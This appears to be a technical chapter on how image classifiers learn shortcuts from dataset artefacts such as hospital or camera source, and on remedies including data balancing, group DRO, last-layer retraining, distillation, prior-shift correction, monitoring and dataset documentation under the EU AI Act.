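Matching patients and controls balances only recorded characteristics, whereas random assignment also balances unrecorded ones. A team cannot randomly assign patients to hospitals, but it can randomise many later steps, such as which scanner digitises a tissue slide, which annotator labels an image or how the software compresses a file.

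Using a single collection protocol doesn't remove artefacts if the protocol treats the labels differently. SNLI's crowd workers wrote one hypothesis of each kind for every caption, yet their wording still indicated the label. Similarly, sampling from a single hospital would not remove chest drains from a set of X-rays, but using only X-rays taken before treatment would.

### When another hospital makes results worse

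The usual advice is to add data from more sources. Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested this in *When More is Less*, using four public collections of chest X-rays: CheXpert, the NIH images, one from Boston and one from Spain. For each of nine labels, they trained one network on a single collection and another on that collection plus a second. They tested both networks on new patients from both collections, which gave 108 comparisons.

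They measured worst-group accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy among four groups of test patients, those with and without the disease at each hospital. Adding images from the second hospital lowered this figure in 47 of the 108 comparisons, even though two of the four groups came from that hospital. When the researchers kept the number of training images constant by replacing some from the first hospital with images from the second, it fell in 51% of comparisons.

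They attribute the harm to the link between hospital and disease that appears when data from two hospitals with different prevalences are combined. A network that uses this link should do better on sick patients at the high-prevalence hospital and healthy patients at the other, and worse on everyone else. This happened in 37 of the 47 cases. The harm also tended to be greater when the added hospital had a lower prevalence than the original one. Adding a second hospital's data almost always helped with enlarged hearts but seldom with pneumonia, although the prevalence of both varied considerably between hospitals. Pneumonia is harder to see, so using the hospital as a clue may help a network more.

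"Worse" here means lower accuracy on the group where the model does worst. In the two-camera example, the predictor that uses the background is right 90% of the time but always wrong about bobcats at camera A, so its worst-group accuracy is zero. Zech and colleagues found that pooling data from two hospitals raised the AUC on a pooled test set, but worst-group accuracy could still have fallen.

The threshold also makes the result harder to interpret. The median worst-group accuracy was 0.16 for pneumonia and 0.36 for enlarged hearts, so the typical network misclassified most of its worst group. Those groups were probably sick patients, whom a network rarely flags if few of its training images are positive. A network that learns that a disease is rare at the second hospital will flag even fewer sick patients there, though it may rank patients no worse. Both networks were tested only at the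 two hospitals, so the experiment doesn't show whether the extra data would help or harm at a third.

### Balancing the labels within each source

Balancing removes the link after collection. Suppose each of the two cameras supplied 1,000 images, so camera A has 900 coyotes and 100 bobcats. If the developers discard 800 of A's coyotes and 800 of B's bobcats at random, each camera has 100 of each species. The camera now multiplies the odds by 0.5/0.5 = 1, and since ln 1 = 0, the sum becomes

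log-odds of coyote = 0 ± 1.39

so only the animal matters. The best predictor now scores 80% at both old cameras and at the third one.

This lowers accuracy at the old cameras by ten points and removes four fifths of the data. Reweighting keeps all the images and counts each of A's bobcats nine times as heavily as each coyote. The unequal weights reduce the effective sample size, commonly measured as (Σw)²/Σw², where w is the weight of an image. For camera A it is 1,800²/(900 × 1² + 100 × 9²) = 360. That is better than the 200 images left after discarding, but the model still trains on only 100 different bobcats and may memorise them.

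Zech and colleagues equalised pneumonia prevalence between two hospitals to study the shortcut. Compton and colleagues tested this as a remedy, removing healthy patients from the lower-prevalence hospital until the two prevalences matched. But by their figures, raising the NIH's pneumonia prevalence from 1.31% to Boston's 6.82% in this way would mean discarding about 81% of the NIH images.

Balancing improved on the unbalanced mixture in 45 of the 47 comparisons where adding the second hospital's data had made the network worse. In 14 of the 47, however, the network trained on one hospital alone was still at least as good as the balanced one. Where the second hospital's data had helped, balancing made the result worse in 26 of 61 comparisons, probably because it discarded useful data. Across all the comparisons, training on two hospitals gave a worse result than training on one 43% of the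 time without balancing and 27% of the time with it. The latter figure fell to 16% when the researchers held the amount of data constant.

Balancing can also fail for a reason other than lost data. Suppose that a disease and one hospital's scanner both make X-rays brighter. Even if the disease is equally common at both hospitals, a network that relies on brightness will flag too many healthy patients at the hospital with the brighter scanner, because it can't distinguish the scanner's effect from the disease's. A network that recognised the scanner perfectly could correct for this. Balancing removes the overall link between hospital and disease, but the two remain linked among images of the same brightness. Consistent with this, balancing failed most often for atelectasis, where the networks' features identified the hospital least accurately (93%, compared with 99%).

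### Training for the worst group

Ordinary training minimises the average loss, a measure of error, over all the training items. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

minimise over θ: the largest of L₁(θ), L₂(θ), …, Lₘ(θ)

where θ stands for the model's adjustable numbers and Lᵢ(θ) is its average loss on group i. Each group is usually a combination of a label and an artefact, such as "bobcat at camera A". The background rule gets every item in two of the four groups wrong, while the animal's appearance gives 80% accuracy in all four, so this objective favours the animal.

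Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, tested the method on three datasets. Waterbirds images show birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. The background usually matches the bird's habitat, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the task is to recognise blond hair, which is rare among the men. In MultiNLI, words such as "never" are associated with contradictions. The table gives worst-group accuracy on test data.

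| | Ordinary, fully trained | Group DRO, fully trained | Ordinary, stopped early | Group DRO, stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 60.0% | 76.9% | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| CelebA | 41.1% | 41.1% | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.7% | 66.4% | 66.0% | 77.7% |

Fully trained networks classified almost every training item correctly, including those in the rare groups, which they had largely memorised. Every group's loss was therefore close to zero, so group DRO had almost nothing left to improve. Stopping training early prevented this, as did a strong penalty on large weights in the two image tasks. Early stopping also made ordinary training much worse on Waterbirds, so the fair comparison there is between group DRO with early stopping (86.0%) and ordinary training without it (60.0%).

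Group DRO requires a group label for every training item, so someone must already know about the artefact and have recorded it. It also cannot help with a group that has no training items, such as COVID-19 patients from the same source as the controls.

### Retraining the last layer

A classifier that uses a shortcut may still have learned the intended features. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained a network on a version of Waterbirds in which the background always matched the bird. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% when bird and background conflicted, but rose to 94% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, almost as high as for a network trained on grey backgrounds. The network could recognise birds but gave too much weight to the background.

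The remedy is to keep the network's features and train only a new last layer, on a small set in which all groups are equally common. In the earlier example, where the classifier's score is w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ and f₂ depends only on the scanner, retraining the last layer leaves f₁ and f₂ unchanged and brings w₂ close to zero. The table gives worst-group accuracy. CivilComments is a collection of online comments in which mentions of religion, race or gender can cause a toxic-language detector to make errors.

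| | Ordinary training | Group DRO | New last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 91.4% | 92.9% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.9% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 77.7% | 74.7% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 69.9% | 70.1% |

Retraining the last layer did about as well as group DRO on three of the four datasets and used far less computation. It needs group labels only for the small set. Average accuracy fell by one to five points, much as balancing the two cameras lowered accuracy on the original ones.

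The method fails if the network never learned the intended features. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this on images with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and a harder object in the bottom half. The network was meant to label each image by the object. When the digit predicted the label perfectly and the object was a car or truck, a new last layer could not recover good performance. It could when the objects were easier or the digit predicted the label only 95% or 99% of the time. Most of the networks in the table had started from general pretraining on photographs or text, which may have supplied many of the intended features.

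Retraining only the last layer may also change a network's behaviour less than retraining the whole network. On images that combine the shape of one object with the surface texture of another, an ordinary network chose the object matching the shape 21% of the time. Training a whole network on images with altered textures raised this to 81%, but training only the last layer on them raised it to just 34%.

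### Removing information about the source

Domain-adversarial training, which Ganin and colleagues introduced in 2016, tries to keep the source out of the features altogether. It trains two classifiers on the same features, one to predict the label and the other to predict the source. The second classifier minimises its own loss, L(source), while the rest of the network minimises

L(label) − λ L(source)

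The minus sign rewards features from which the second classifier cannot identify the source, and λ sets the size of the reward.

The method works against its purpose when the mix of labels differs between sources. At camera A, the share of animals that look like coyotes is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74%, and at camera B it is 26%. Someone who saw only the animal could guess the camera correctly 74% of the time, so the training penalises the feature it should preserve. Balancing the species within each camera makes both shares 50% and removes the conflict. Another version of the method removes source information separately within each class. This also avoids the conflict, because 80% of coyotes look like coyotes at either camera.

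### Do these methods help at new sources?

Group DRO and last-layer retraining did well on tests with the same groups as the training data in different proportions. A new hospital or camera is a harder test because it brings artefacts that were not in the training data. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared ordinary training with eight methods designed for such changes. They used seven image collections, each divided into several sources, and held out one source at a time for testing. They trained 45,900 networks in all, giving every method the same network architecture, augmentations and number of attempts to choose settings. The table gives accuracy on the held-out sources for some of the methods.

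| | Average of seven collections | Camera traps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 67.0% | 47.2% |
| Group DRO, with sources as groups | 65.5% | 47.0% |
| Domain-adversarial training | 66.4% | 48.4% |
| Domain-adversarial training within each class | 66.1% | 47.6% |
| Matching the mean and covariance of features across sources (CORAL) | 67.2% | 46.4% |
| Matching the whole distribution of features across sources (MMD) | 66.8% | 49.3% |

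No method beat ordinary training by more than one point on average. MMD led by two points on the camera-trap images, which came from the 2018 study, but the standard error of that lead is 1.4.

How the researchers chose the settings mattered more than which method they used. The table's results come from settings chosen on held-out images from the training sources. When the researchers instead chose settings on labelled images from the test location, which few teams would have, ordinary training scored 52.7% on the camera traps. That was a larger gain than any special method brought. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a method is incomplete if it doesn't specify how to choose its settings.

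*WILDS* similarly reports that, for shifts that arise in practice, the performance gap between familiar and new data remained with the existing methods it tested. Its ten datasets are not a fair sample of all shifts, because its developers chose only ones where performance dropped. The paper also describes several realistic shifts that reduced performance only slightly, such as product reviews from different categories and driving scenes from different places.

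One proposed explanation is that the special methods sacrifice too much accuracy on the training data. They minimise the training loss plus a penalty for differences between sources, and *Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk* (2023) suggests that this can hurt performance on both old and new data. It proposes reducing the penalty only as far as possible without raising the training loss above its minimum. That could not help with the two cameras, because the predictor that works at the third camera makes twice as many errors on the training data as the predictor that fits that data best.

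The comparison is also evidence that more general improvements work. Its ordinary training beat the best published results for special methods on four collections by one to two points. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz credit this mainly to a larger pretrained network, stronger augmentation and careful tuning. They describe augmentation as a way of removing features, which helps if the removed features differ between sources. In targeted augmentation, researchers choose those features deliberately, for example by pasting animals onto other backgrounds from a suitable habitat. Better pretraining probably also explains much of the fall in errors at new camera locations since 2018.

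### Learning from a specialist

Boland and colleagues developed a method for medical images that uses a small clean dataset to guide training on a larger one with an artefact. They first train a "teacher" network on the clean images. A "student" network then learns from the large dataset, with an extra penalty whenever its predictions differ from the teacher's. This is called knowledge distillation. The penalty also applies inside the network, where small classifiers attached to the intermediate layers of both networks make predictions of their own:

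total loss = loss on the labels + Σ KL(student at layer i ‖ teacher at layer i)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when two sets of predicted probabilities are the same and grows as they differ.

One test involved detecting a collapsed lung in CheXpert images. The researchers gave the teacher a fifth of the images and added an artificial artefact to the rest, either faint noise or a small square. The table shows the results when the artefact almost perfectly predicted the disease. Each figure is the gap between the share of sick patients detected in images where the artefact agreed with the label and the share detected in images where it conflicted, so zero is ideal.

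| | Noise | Square in a fixed place | Square in a random place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without any artefact | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Ordinary training | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| Group DRO | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.70 |
| Pasting in patches from other images | 0.98 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Distillation from the teacher | 0.37 | 0.09 | 0.05 |

Distillation also helped on X-rays from another institution. When the fixed square predicted the disease perfectly in training, ordinary training gave an AUC of 0.548 on these X-rays, while distillation gave 0.759, about the same as training without the artefact (0.737). Penalising only the student's final predictions worked much less well, so guidance at the intermediate layers was important.

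Group DRO can probably perform better than this comparison suggests. Boland and colleagues used its developers' recommended settings without tuning them for these datasets, and its performance depends heavily on how strongly the training prevents memorisation. They also did not test last-layer retraining, the most obvious alternative for a team with a few clean images.

The teacher needs few images. On the skin-lesion data, 56 were enough for a substantial benefit, though more worked better. But those images must be free of the artefact. When the noise or the fixed square appeared in just 5% of the teacher's positive images, the student was noticeably worse. Someone therefore has to recognise the artefact and find images without it, which is feasible for a chest drain but much harder for a trace that a scanner leaves across the whole image. The tests also used artificial artefacts, so they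 do not show how well the method handles real drains or scanners.

### Correcting for a new prevalence

If only the prevalence differs at a new hospital, nobody has to retrain the model. By Bayes' rule, the odds of disease given an image x are

P(y = 1 | x) / P(y = 0 | x) = [P(x | y = 1) / P(x | y = 0)] × [P(y = 1) / P(y = 0)]

The first factor on the right describes what sick and healthy patients' images look like, and the second is the odds before anyone sees the image, the prior odds. In a pure prior shift only the second factor changes, so

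new odds = old odds × (new prior odds / old prior odds)

Suppose a network trained at Mount Sinai, where the prevalence of pneumonia was 34.2%, is used at NIH, where it was 1.2%. The prior odds fall from 0.342/0.658 = 0.520 to 0.012/0.988 = 0.0121, so the correction multiplies the predicted odds by 0.0234. A prediction of 50%, which is odds of 1, becomes odds of 0.0234, or a probability of about 2.3%. When Zech and colleagues did this without a correction, the slope of actual against predicted frequency was 0.047 instead of 1. The correction scales a prediction of 50% by a factor close to that slope, so the change in prevalence alone could account for most of the error.

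The correction multiplies every patient's odds by the same number. This doesn't change the ranking of patients within the hospital, and therefore doesn't change the AUC there, so the correction cannot make a poor detector better. It also requires P(x | y) to be the same at both hospitals, which is no longer true if one has a new scanner or a different labelling rule.

A small sample gives only a rough estimate of the new prevalence. If radiologists find six cases among 500 images, the estimate is 1.2%, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.4% to 2.6%. The corrected probability for the same patient could then be anywhere from 0.8% to 5%, which is still far closer to the truth than 50%.

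### Local training and monitoring

When the images have changed too, a hospital or field station can fine-tune the model on its own labelled data. This can make the model worse, as ordinary fine-tuning did at the 20 camera traps where Jeon and colleagues tried it. A team should therefore keep the original model and compare the two on data from a later period before switching.

Fine-tuning on one source also brings back that source's artefacts. A model tuned to a single hospital may learn patterns specific to its scanners and scheduling, and perform better there as long as those stay the same. The model then needs rechecking whenever the hospital buys a scanner or changes how it refers patients.

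Monitoring changes in the images and the model's outputs is easy, but detecting a loss of accuracy requires labelled cases. Collecting these takes a lot of work when a disease is rare. If a model detects 80% of pneumonia cases, a hospital needs around 50 cases to estimate that share to within about 11 percentage points. At a prevalence of 1.2%, finding 50 cases by random sampling means labelling about 4,200 images. Checking only the images the model flagged would be quicker, but would leave out every case the model missed.

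### Documentation and law

Most of these remedies depend on knowing where each item came from. Kirichenko and colleagues point out that nearly all the methods for handling known artefacts use group labels at some stage, if only to choose their settings. If the dataset doesn't record which scanner produced each item, nobody can balance the data by scanner or keep scanners apart in a test.

In *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), Gebru and colleagues proposed that every dataset come with answers to a standard list of questions about why its creators made it, what it contains, how they collected, cleaned and labelled the data, which uses are suitable and who maintains it. STANDING Together, an international project on health data, recommends that dataset publishers describe who is in the data, who is missing, how the data came about and what biases they know of. It also recommends that people who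 build on a dataset identify the groups of patients at risk of worse results and report how the model performs for them. Both datasheets and the STANDING Together recommendations are voluntary.

Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act makes some of this a legal duty for systems the Act classes as high-risk, which include many medical devices but not software for sorting wildlife pictures. Developers must manage how they collect, label and clean their data, record where it came from, and examine it for biases that could affect health, safety or fundamental rights. The data must be relevant and sufficiently representative. As far as the system's purpose requires, it must also reflect the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting where people will use the system. A company that trained a pneumonia detector only on data from New York would have to consider whether that data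 suits a hospital in Spain.

These duties do not apply yet. In 2025, Boland and colleagues expected the Act to take effect in 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk duties. The new dates are 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026). The later date is for AI in products already covered by EU product-safety law, such as medical devices.

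Documentation alone does not change a model. A network trained on the pooled pneumonia data would have learned the same shortcut even if a datasheet had listed the prevalence at each hospital. But a reader of that datasheet could have calculated before any training that predicting pneumonia from the hospital alone would give an AUC of about 0.86. Documentation also covers only what its authors know, and a datasheet for Mount Sinai's images might well have left out the inverted X-rays.
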